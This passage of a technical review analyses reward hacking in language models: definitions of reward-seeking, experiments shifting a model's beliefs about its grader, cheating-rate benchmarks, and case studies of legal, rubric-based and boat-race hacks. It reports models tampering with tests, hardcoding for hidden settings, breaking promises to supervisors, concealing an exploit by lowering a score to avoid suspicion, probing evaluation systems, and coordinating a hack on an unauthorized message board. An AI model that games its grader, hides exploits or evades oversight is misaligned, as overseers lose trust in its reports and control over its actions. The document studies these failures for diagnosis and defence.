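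The loosest definition counts any exploit as working against the grader. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses a standard of this kind for the institute's tests. It defines cheating as reaching a goal through an unintended shortcut that lies outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, and the label doesn't imply deceptive intent. An observer can check for this from a record of what the model did, but the definition is too broad for diagnosis. A policy that has learned to write "Certainly" because a faulty verifier rewards the word is exploiting its grader, but calling that adversarial would hide the difference between adversarial behaviour and causal failure.

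A stricter reading requires the policy to represent its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents whatever grades it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model during training, a test script during an evaluation or a monitor after release. The definition excludes a game-playing agent that circled to hit targets for points instead of finishing a boat race, because it needed no concept of a grader. The same model can be reward-seeking on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

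The strictest definition of adversarial behaviour, and the closest to Garrabrant's, requires the policy to satisfy the grader as a means to a goal of its own. For example, a policy might behave well during training so that training does not change it. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking. In terminal reward-seeking, the grader's approval is itself the goal. This resembles a cobra effect, because developers create the goal by rewarding the metric.

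The difference matters most when oversight weakens. A policy that values approval for its own sake will keep trying to please any grader it believes is present, while one that is protecting another goal has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect that goal. Both behave the same way while the grader still has power over them, and Højmark and colleagues' test does not distinguish them. Telling them apart would require keeping the grader's preferences fixed and varying whether its verdict has any consequences.

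### Reasoning that mentions the grader

The simplest evidence is a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. Højmark and colleagues studied *checkpoints* (saved versions) from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of runs and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They also searched for or read the grader's files in up to a third of runs.

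Much of this could be innocent. Programmers think about tests too, because tests are part of how a client specifies the work, and a coding agent normally reads the files in its workspace. A model can also reason about its grader and still do what the user wanted, so the reasoning is evidence of reward-seeking only if it changes what the model does.

A lack of reasoning about the grader is only weak evidence that a model isn't working against it. In the o3 tests, actions aimed at the grader were more common than reasoning about it. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks and found that the models whose reasoning it could read often cheated without writing anything about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because it controls how much reasoning it writes. In other runs, a model wrote about whether an action would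 be cheating and then took it.

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite two Anthropic reports that did this. In one, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In the other, researchers suppressed the representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The second result is more informative because it shows that the representation helped the model earn reward. That reward may still have been deserved, since representing what a grader expects could also help a model format a correct answer properly.

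### Changing what the model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking policy should behave differently when its beliefs about the grader change and everything else stays the same. The obvious way to test this is to describe a different grader in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize the test. In one case when Højmark and colleagues tried this, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code in the style users preferred.

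They therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a world in which graders reward a particular coding style. The documents never show a model following the graders' preference, because the model being trained could then imitate that behaviour.

One innocent explanation remains. A model that learns that graders reward a certain style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to be helpful. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a convention that the documents attributed to EU law, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law. To rule this out, the final method sets the grader against another party and trains two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the other learns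 the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of A when users prefer A)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For their main results, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to that version's training rather than to the test, partly because the original model already tended to favour the grader. This explanation is plausible,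 but the method is still less well validated for comparing the grader with users, a comparison that developers care about.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, training 36 copies of each and testing them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Between the earliest and latest checkpoints, the average gap in the grader's favour grew against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against EU law, which served as a control. Gaps that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, since that should have widened the other gaps too. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

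In the honesty test, the model needs a certain tool to complete a coding task, but to get access it must promise a supervisor not to use the tool. The table shows how often the model broke this promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with believing that the grader rewards honesty, believing that it rewards finishing the task roughly doubles the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplies the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty, which made it keep its promise even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest, since its 87% rate of breaking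 the promise was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. The late checkpoint was similarly sensitive to what the grader rewards on a second test, which involved falsifying reports.

A policy that first learns an exploit by trial and error may become reward-seeking as a result. The safety organization Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks until they regularly tampered with their tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader than those exploits, though the effect was much larger in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi K2.5.

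An Anthropic study from November 2025, led by Monte MacDiarmid, supports the same conclusion. As Højmark and colleagues summarize it, training on overt reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those used in training. The effect was weaker when instructions narrowed the gap between what developers intend and what training rewards. Two policies could therefore use the same exploit but behave differently elsewhere, depending on whether they had learned to treat the exploit as permitted.

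The test of beliefs has several limits. Højmark and colleagues used it mostly on short tasks, and had to refine the documents and training recipe extensively before the test worked reliably. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family. If the test finds no gap in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs. In most settings, the result also comes from only one trained copy. When the researchers trained a smaller model five times in one setting, the final rates differed by only 4 points, but the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

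Imitation can also look like sensitivity to a grader. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models, in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Some experiments changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most agents also copied one labelled as rejected. An agent that responded only to the reviewer's verdict would have been unlikely to copy a rejected cheat, so imitation probably explains much of the behaviour.

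Copying does not explain why 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when there was nothing to copy. Those agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and some may have taken this as permission to cheat. Seeing a cheat also affected later work. On a new problem with no earlier submissions, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

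### Hiding the exploit

Concealment is stronger evidence, because hiding something makes sense only if one expects somebody to object. But an exploit can go unmentioned without being deliberately hidden. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Often they reported the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules.

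Concealment is more convincing evidence that a policy is working against its grader when it lowers the policy's own score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Random error, unfamiliar outputs and non-causal features all explain why a policy gets a higher score than it deserves, but none of them explains why it would lower its score on purpose. The model was clearly taking oversight into account, but its goal is less clear. It may have wanted only a score that would survive inspection, in which case it was still seeking reward, with more foresight, rather than pursuing an independent goal.

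A model's persistence is easily mistaken for hostility. AISI describes a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. Although the behaviour is alarming from a security point of view, a model would do the same if it single-mindedly pursued its assigned goal and ignored the limits on how to reach it.

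When several agents are involved, investigators may need to read what the agents wrote to one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board. Two members of METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI to form their own view of what the agents had done and why. Coordination on that scale is hard to explain as a habit that happened to score well, but it does not show whether the agents had a goal of their own or were pursuing an assigned one by unacceptable means.

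### Fitting a benchmark without an attacker

An exploit that works on one grader and fails on another need not have been designed for the first. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows that selection can produce such an exploit when nobody has asked for one. Three frontier models wrote GPU programs for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model proposed a revised program, and the search kept it only if it scored better than the current one on a few test settings. After 10–15 rounds, Gallego measured the final program on a setting that the search had never used.

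Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting program on the test settings, 16 were wrong on the new setting or had no similar speedup there. Gallego examined each of these 16 to find the cause.

| Why the gain did not carry over | Programs |
|---|---|
| The program was tuned to the test settings and slow elsewhere | 9 |
| The program gave wrong results on a setting that was never tested | 2 |
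| The general strategy suited only the test data or sizes | 3 |
| The hardware left no room for improvement on the new setting | 2 |

In one case, the final program ran at 8.14 times the original speed on the test settings but only 0.90 times on the new setting. The search measured speed only on the test settings, so it did not select for programs that were also fast elsewhere.

Gallego's conclusion that selection pressure is enough, with no intent required, is somewhat too strong for some of the cases. The language models that proposed the changes sometimes stated that they were optimizing for "the benchmark case", so they were representing the test at least to some extent. Their earlier training may also have inclined them to write such programs. The best evidence for Gallego's conclusion is a program that ran at 2.10 times the original speed on the test settings but 0.34 times on the new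 setting. It contained no special code for the test settings, and the model's reasoning over ten rounds never mentioned the kind of input that the new setting used.

Three of Gallego's task descriptions mistakenly revealed a setting that was meant to stay hidden, and some models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the search, all four cases of such code disappeared, and one model's result on the hidden setting fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original speed. A reward-seeker would be expected to respond this way to a change in only the description of the test, but a programmer told that a program must handle two cases also has good reason to write code for both. Højmark and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by making the grader reward the opposite of what the user wants.

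The amount by which a score is inflated does not reveal intent either. Suppose scores can vary over a range B, the search uses N test settings drawn at random, and it receives k bits of feedback in total. Gallego proves that, with probability at least 1 − β, the final score overstates true performance by no more than

B × √( [(k + 1) log 2 + log(1/β)] / (2N) )

If a search runs for 10 rounds and the only feedback in each is whether the new program beat the old one, then k = 10. With three test settings and β = 0.05, the bound is 1.33B, which is uninformative because it exceeds the whole range of scores. Reducing it to 0.1B would take about 530 settings. The bound doesn't depend on what the program's author is trying to do. Gallego also proves that if programs can recognize which setting they are running on, a fixed procedure that only compares scores can inflate the result at the same rate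 as the bound, up to a constant factor. Heavy inflation is therefore a sign of too much feedback from too few tests, whether or not there is an adversary.

These results come from one type of chip and mostly from one search per model and task. Gallego repeated three of the searches. In one, the program failed on the new setting in almost the same way as before, but through different code. In another, the original gain did not recur. The repeated failure suggests that the test creates the pressure to exploit it, and that chance partly determines which exploit appears.

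An exploit that transfers to other graders is no more revealing than one that doesn't, since Zhou's convincing wrong answers also fooled judges that weren't used in training. A more informative test would be to tell the policy about a new grader and watch what it does before any training against that grader. A learned habit should persist for a while, whereas a policy that represents its grader could adapt at once.

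### What a cheating rate measures

Developers rarely have time to run such experiments on every model, and published comparisons usually report how often models cheat. METR described reward hacking in frontier models in June 2025. Højmark and colleagues report that a year later, METR recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

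The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

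Differences this large matter to anyone choosing a model, but they don't show what causes the behaviour. Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. Carelessness could explain this just as well as an intent to deceive a grader.

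The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that misunderstands the rules in 2 of the 25 scenarios, and breaks them every time in those two, would have a rate of 8%. So would a model that exploits its grader on purpose in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first model needs clearer instructions, while the second may be a case of adversarial failure. A very low rate is also ambiguous, because a reward-seeking model that recognizes a test of its honesty has an incentive to pass it.

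Rates also depend heavily on the test. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capabilities and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that the details of training matter more. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives AISI's figures as 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. With 475 runs per model, each figure has a standard error of 1 to 2 percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

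Changing the instructions can affect the cheating rate more than switching among those five models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Some of the cheating under the ordinary prompt may therefore have come from unclear rules. But the warning also gave a reward-seeking model a reason to stop, so either explanation could account for the drop.

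Under the stricter prompts, the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. The models could have been looking for ways around the rules, but models that took the instructions too literally would have shifted in the same direction, because the instructions specifically prohibited web searches for the solution. In four models, the stricter prompts increased cheating, which neither explanation predicts.

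The detection method also affects which cases are included in a rate. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, an AI judge and a check for edited test files on programming problems. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. In Gallego's study, by contrast, some of the worst failures appeared only when the program ran on a new setting. A judge can recognize tampering from a record of the agent's actions, but it may miss that legitimate-looking code is slow or incorrect on untested inputs.

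Gallego therefore recommends publishing the cause of each failure along with the failure rate. In the study, 2 of the 16 failures involved no gaming, while at least four programs passed using code written for a setting that was supposed to be hidden. For agents, evaluators could also report whether the rule was explicit, whether an honest solution was possible, and whether the model still cheated when it believed the grader would reward honesty.

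## Diagnosing documented cases

Few developers have the resources to run every test on a failing run, so it makes sense to start with tests that use existing logs and leave those that need new training runs until last. The published cases below show how much developers can learn from the tests that take fewer resources.

### A working order for the tests

Most results rule out one explanation without confirming another. The table runs roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

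| Test | What it requires | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read outputs from several checkpoints | Saved outputs | They are as good as before | A real decline, so the trusted score is wrong |
| Grade the same outputs again | Another pass of the grader | The scores repeat | Random grader errors |
| Raise n in best-of-n | New samples and trusted scores | True reward falls | Simple noise alone |
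| Edit a suspected feature | Rewrites, scored twice | The proxy reward stays the same | That feature as the cause |
| Use graders that played no part in training | Several other graders | They rate the outputs just as highly | An error peculiar to the training grader |
| Change a limit, such as answer length | New samples, but no training | The failure stays the same | The limit as the immediate cause |
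| Train new reward models, one on base outputs and one on current outputs | New labels and some training | Both still overrate the current outputs | Chance errors in the old labels, or a lack of labels for such outputs |
| Remove the feature from the reward and train again | A full training run | True reward still falls | That feature as the only cause |
| Change what copies of the model believe about the grader | Many training runs | The copies side with the grader against users | A habit that ignores the grader |

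Reading the outputs comes first because it can make other tests unnecessary. For agents, reading works much better if developers have kept the agent's reasoning. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 look for hacks in records of agents working at a command line. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks when it could read the reasoning and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. If the records show an agent hiding what it did, developers have good reason to run the last test earlier.

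### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward ignored the answer and measured only what the text looked like:

proxy = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

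Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the base policy's average, capped at 3 in either direction. The table gives results on 320 new questions.

| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answered in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

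The missing answers account for the whole drop in accuracy, because the model answered 10.9% of the questions and got 65.7% of those right, which gives an overall accuracy of 7.2%. It is unclear whether the model could still answer correctly, since the 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers, and on a separate set of 84 questions it answered 5 and got 1 right.

The answers probably disappeared because most responses reached the 256-token limit before the answer line. In the training logs, the average response length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training. In one published example, the base policy correctly replied with only "Answer: Yes". The trained policy wrote 203 words about the contract clause, with no citations, jargon or answer line. Someone should read the other unanswered responses, because some may state a conclusion in prose that the automatic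 check missed.

Random grader error is easy to rule out, because the proxy is a fixed formula that always gives the same text the same score.

The diagnosis depends on the choice of trusted score. During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked a score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On the 320 questions, this score averages 0.10 before training (50% right minus 40% wrong) and 0.03 afterwards (7.2% minus 3.7%). A developer who watched only this score would think training had done very little, when it had made the model stop answering most questions.

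### Causal or extreme-value failure?

On the causal reading, citations, jargon and length accompany good legal work because people who know the law tend to write that way, so adding them to a response does not make it correct. The formula shows how much each edit would raise the proxy reward. The reward for length stops growing at about 308 words, which is three standard deviations above the average of 108, so one standard deviation is about 67 words. The extra 86 words per response are therefore worth about 0.39 points. The logged proxy reward rose by about 1.4 points, from −0.35 at step 15 to an average of 1.02 in the second half of training. Citations and jargon therefore account for most of the increase, although the added length probably caused most of the damage.

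The effect of each edit on quality is missing. An easy way to measure part of it would be to cut each response short, append "Answer:" and record the model's next word. This would also show whether the model can still answer, and it would use all 320 questions instead of 35.

The causal label fits only loosely, because it applies to proxies that start out positively correlated with quality. Before training, a score that depended almost entirely on length was slightly negatively related to correctness.

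If extreme values are the cause, length becomes harmful only near the 256-token limit. Responses can grow at first and still leave room for the answer line, but beyond a certain length they don't. The limit allows about 193 words, while the reward for length keeps growing up to 308 words. This resembles the boundary mechanism described in "Testing whether the failure comes from extreme values".

Unfamiliar outputs are a less likely explanation, since accuracy fell before the policy had moved far. Accuracy on the 84 questions fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45, when the logged KL divergence was only 0.007. If that figure covered whole responses, accuracy could differ from the base policy's by at most about 6 percentage points, too little to explain this drop, so it is probably a per-token average. The divergence for a whole response would then be about 1 nat.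 Best-of-8 sampling can move a policy that far, so many of these responses were ones the base policy already produced fairly often.

The two readings are compatible. Rewarding a feature that doesn't cause quality explains why the policy padded its responses, and the limit explains why the padding destroyed accuracy instead of just wasting space.

Sahoo and Shenk don't settle whether the policy learned not to commit to an answer or the length limit cut the answer off. They prove that never answering is optimal under a proxy that doesn't penalize it. But the proof assumes that a response can earn the same reward with or without an answer line, so the policy has no reason to prefer either. Not answering is strictly better only if responses with answers are shorter.

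They propose sampling from the trained model again with a larger token limit. If the model then finishes with an answer, the original limit was cutting it off. If it stops without one, it has learned not to answer. If it keeps writing until it reaches the new limit, the test is inconclusive, and they could repeat the training with a larger limit. The reward for length stops growing at 308 words, which is about 410 tokens at the same number of tokens per word, so a limit of 500 tokens would leave room for an answer.

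Ordinary reinforcement of long responses is enough to explain the result, and the prompt did not mention the grader. The data contain no evidence of a strategy, although the paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention".

### A diagnostic that shared the proxy's features

Sahoo and Shenk also designed a "Confidence Theater Score" to detect responses that look lawyerly whether or not they are correct. The score combined citations, jargon and length, the same features as the proxy, so a rise in the score showed only that training had worked as designed.

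Its scaling made it even less useful. For a response with an ordinary number of citations and legal terms, the score is roughly

1 / (1 + exp(−0.25 × (words − 10.8) / 10.8))

A response of 108 words, the average length before training, scores about 0.90, and one of 193 words scores 0.99. The score therefore had little room to rise, and adding a citation to an average response would increase it by only about 0.003.

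A second diagnostic checked whether citations had a plausible form. It passed all 12 case names found in the trained model's responses to the 84 questions, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Developers would have to look up such cases in a legal database to tell whether they exist. That lookup would work better as the trusted score because its errors would be mostly unrelated to the proxy's.

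### Six hacks with a known cause

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided much of this uncertainty by planting the flaw themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one AI judge grades each response against a list of criteria and another looks for a planted feature:

proxy = clean score + 0.5 if the feature is present

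The features were particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a rigid format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on general instructions and on medical questions. Hacking emerged in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were tone on general instructions and format on medical questions. The researchers think these features were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

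The study dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measures each passed a threshold: the gap between the proxy and clean scores, and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature. It tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step. The gap is 0.5 times the share of responses that earn the bonus, so both conditions measure how common the feature is, not whether quality has fallen.

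Wang and colleagues also measured how closely each feature was entangled with the task during the first 60 steps. They divided the odds of finding the feature in a good response by the odds of finding it in a bad one. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad responses. The last column of the table gives the trained policy's score on a separate test of the same kind of task.

| Tasks and planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Test score |
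|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| General, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| General, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Medical, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

Training without the bonus gave test scores of 33.3 on general instructions and 47.4 on medical questions, higher than any hacked policy. This comparison is the most convincing evidence in any of these cases, because the bonus was the only intended difference between the runs. The base policy scored 31.7 and 42.8, so two of the medical hacks only reduced the improvement from training, while the other four hacks left the policy worse than it was before training.

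The formula was the same throughout the self-praise runs, but the policy took a long time to find the flaw in it. The planted feature therefore stayed rare for more than 450 steps before it spread. A developer who didn't know about the bonus could easily mistake this pattern for a proxy breaking down at extreme values.

Wang and colleagues conclude that policies discover a flaw sooner when the feature is more entangled with good work. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but their other results fit this conclusion less well. They repeated two of the settings, format on general instructions and words on medical questions, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and also calculated the ratios over 30 steps. Format had the higher odds ratio in five of the six comparisons, yet the policy always discovered it later. The timing may also depend on how hard a feature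 is to produce. When asked directly, the model produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with 95–100% for the other features.

The clean score is an imperfect trusted score because it is part of the reward, so the policy may exploit its errors too. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement is fairly close but does not rule out a small consistent bias.

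### OpenAI's boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

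None of the four labels fits the boat-racing case well. Noise is not the problem, because the game counts points exactly. Extreme-value failure is possible if high-scoring human players also race well, but a score 20% above the human average is not very extreme. Causal failure fits better, because players usually hit targets as they race, but hitting targets does not get the boat to the finish. However, OpenAI only assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, so there may never have been an observed correlation to break. The adversarial label does not fit, because the agent had no concept of a grader.

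DeepMind (2020) explains the failure without these labels. The points were a *shaping reward*, an extra reward meant to guide learning, and changed which behaviour was optimal. Designers could in principle find such a mistake before training by working out which behaviour earns the most points. A simple experiment would be to award points for each target only once and see whether the agent then finishes the race.

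### Tests the published data allow

| Test | Legal model | CHERRL | Boat race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outputs | One pair of examples | Five researchers rated 120 responses | Behaviour described |
| Grading again | Unnecessary, fixed formula | Missing | Unnecessary, exact score |
| Trusted score | Three early checkpoints and the final policy | Clean score throughout, plus separate tests | Whether the boat finished |
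| Editing the feature | Effect on proxy only | Effect on proxy only | Missing |
| Changing a limit | Proposed | Missing | Missing |
| Training without the feature | Missing | Done | Missing |
| Changing beliefs about the grader | Missing | Missing | Not applicable |

The diagnosis is strongest for CHERRL because the researchers could train without the flaw. In the other two cases, the causal explanation is plausible but untested.

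### Would two people reach the same diagnosis?

The cause of each hack in CHERRL is known, so it can also be used to test how well detectors identify causes. Wang and colleagues gave eight automatic detectors the tasks, responses and grading criteria, but no information about the planted features. On the medical self-praise run, six detectors raised an alert. Three attributed the hack to self-praise, two to formatting and one to length. One of the two that chose formatting dated the onset to step 459, one step from the reference, so a detector can date a hack accurately and still misidentify its cause.

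People agreed well on an easier task. Five of the researchers, who knew which feature to look for, rated it as absent, weak or dominant in 120 responses. All five agreed on 85 of them, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

Detecting a hack is also easier than explaining it. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven datasets, each with its own labels, into six categories such as sycophancy and reward tampering. The best detectors distinguished hacks from honest work with over 93% accuracy. But the categories describe what a model did, not why the reward failed. A program with hardcoded answers counts as "evaluation gaming" whether the policy learned the trick by trial and error or set out to fool its grader.

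Belenky and colleagues apply Garrabrant's four labels to agents' hacks, but their examples show how unstable the labels are. They call it extremal when an agent told to maximize test coverage writes trivial tests that check no logic, and causal when a model told to add unit tests writes passing tests without the development work that would make the code correct. Under Garrabrant's definitions, both are most naturally causal, because the new tests raise the metric without improving the code.

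A single run can also receive more than one label. An agent in the *Terminal Wrench* collection could read the answer key and print the expected output. Bercovich and colleagues allow a run to belong to several categories, and this one would count as both "structural extraction" and "output spoofing". Belenky and colleagues label structural extraction adversarial and output spoofing extremal.

Under Garrabrant's definitions, the same run would be causal, because printing the expected output raises the score without doing the task. The extremal label fits poorly, since a pass/fail verifier gives this hack the same score as an honest solution. The adversarial label requires an agent with a different goal, but these agents were prompted to look for ways past the verifier, so the agent may just have been following instructions.

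Some disagreements would remain even with the original definitions. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a mistake about causes can produce noise-driven or extreme-value failure when the regulator only selects among existing states. A planted feature in CHERRL that was unrelated to quality could therefore pass for noise under best-of-n, as padding could. Two people are more likely to agree on the test results, such as "adding self-praise raises the proxy by 0.5, and training without the bonus gives better answers", so anyone who publishes a label should publish these results with it.

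## Does the remedy depend on the diagnosis?

A diagnosis is worth the effort only if it changes what developers do next. Some remedies depend on the cause. More labels, for instance, reduce random error, but they don't stop a reward model from relying on a non-causal feature that accompanies quality in every batch of data. Other remedies, such as keeping the checkpoint that scores best on a trusted evaluation, work much the same way whatever the cause.

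### Remedies for each mechanism

In the table, "shown" means an experiment supports the entry, "argued" means it rests on theory or indirect evidence, and "untested" means it has neither.

| Remedy | Noise | Extreme values | Non-causal feature | Adversarial behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | Helps (shown) | Helps a little (argued) | No help if the data favour the feature (argued) | Untested |
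| Averaging several graders | Helps (shown) | Helps if their errors differ (argued) | Fails if all of them reward the feature (shown) | Untested |
| Early stopping or a KL penalty | Gives up gains (argued) | Helps, but a KL penalty can fail against huge errors (shown) | Limits the damage (argued) | Untested |
| Fresh labels on current outputs | No better than other new labels (argued) | Helps (shown) | Helps if annotators ignore the feature (argued) | Untested |
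| Removing a feature from the reward | No effect (argued) | Helps only if that feature runs to extremes (argued) | Helps, but may expose another flaw (shown) | The policy may switch exploits (argued) |
| Independent verification | Helps (shown) | Helps (argued) | Helps (shown) | Helps unless the policy can fool the verifier too (argued) |
| Hiding the grader | No effect (argued) | No effect (argued) | Doesn't stop trial and error (shown) | Removes some exploits (argued) |

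The last column has no "shown" entries because researchers can hardly test a remedy for adversarial failure before they have confirmed a case of it. Hiding the grader comes closest to earning one. When Gallego removed a test setting from the task description, the special code for it disappeared, but an honest programmer might have written that code too. Hiding the grader does little against exploits learned by trial and error, since the legal model learned to pad its responses even though its prompt never mentioned a grader.

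### When the highest score is still the best choice

Diagnosis matters most clearly when the error is pure noise, because the usual reaction to a widening gap between proxy and true reward is then wrong. In the earlier example, where true reward has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, choosing the best of 16 answers instead of the best of 4 increases the proxy's overestimate from about 0.2 to about 0.4 points, but it also raises the average true reward from 0.92 to 1.58.

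A developer who saw the gap nearly double and went back to 4 answers would lose 0.66 points of true reward. The proxy overstates the progress, but the answer with the highest score is still the best choice. Collecting more labels would improve the choice further.

### What a KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues trained a policy under KL penalties of several strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, so it affected the gold score much as early stopping would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

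If the two remedies are equivalent, early stopping is more practical, because a single run with saved checkpoints provides many stopping points to compare, while each penalty strength needs its own run.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why a KL penalty is such a blunt tool. Suppose the verifier gives a reward of 0 or 1 and initially accepts 70% of outputs, and the penalty has strength β. With idealized training, the KL divergence can then never exceed (1 − 0.7)/β, and the probability of any kind of output can change by at most

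√(KL/2)

With β = 10, the KL divergence stays below 0.03 nats, so wrong answers that the verifier accepts can become at most 12 percentage points more common. The same limit applies to correct answers, because the penalty restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction. A penalty strong enough to guarantee little hacking therefore allows little learning. With β = 0.1, the limit is above 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

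### Penalizing extreme outputs more heavily

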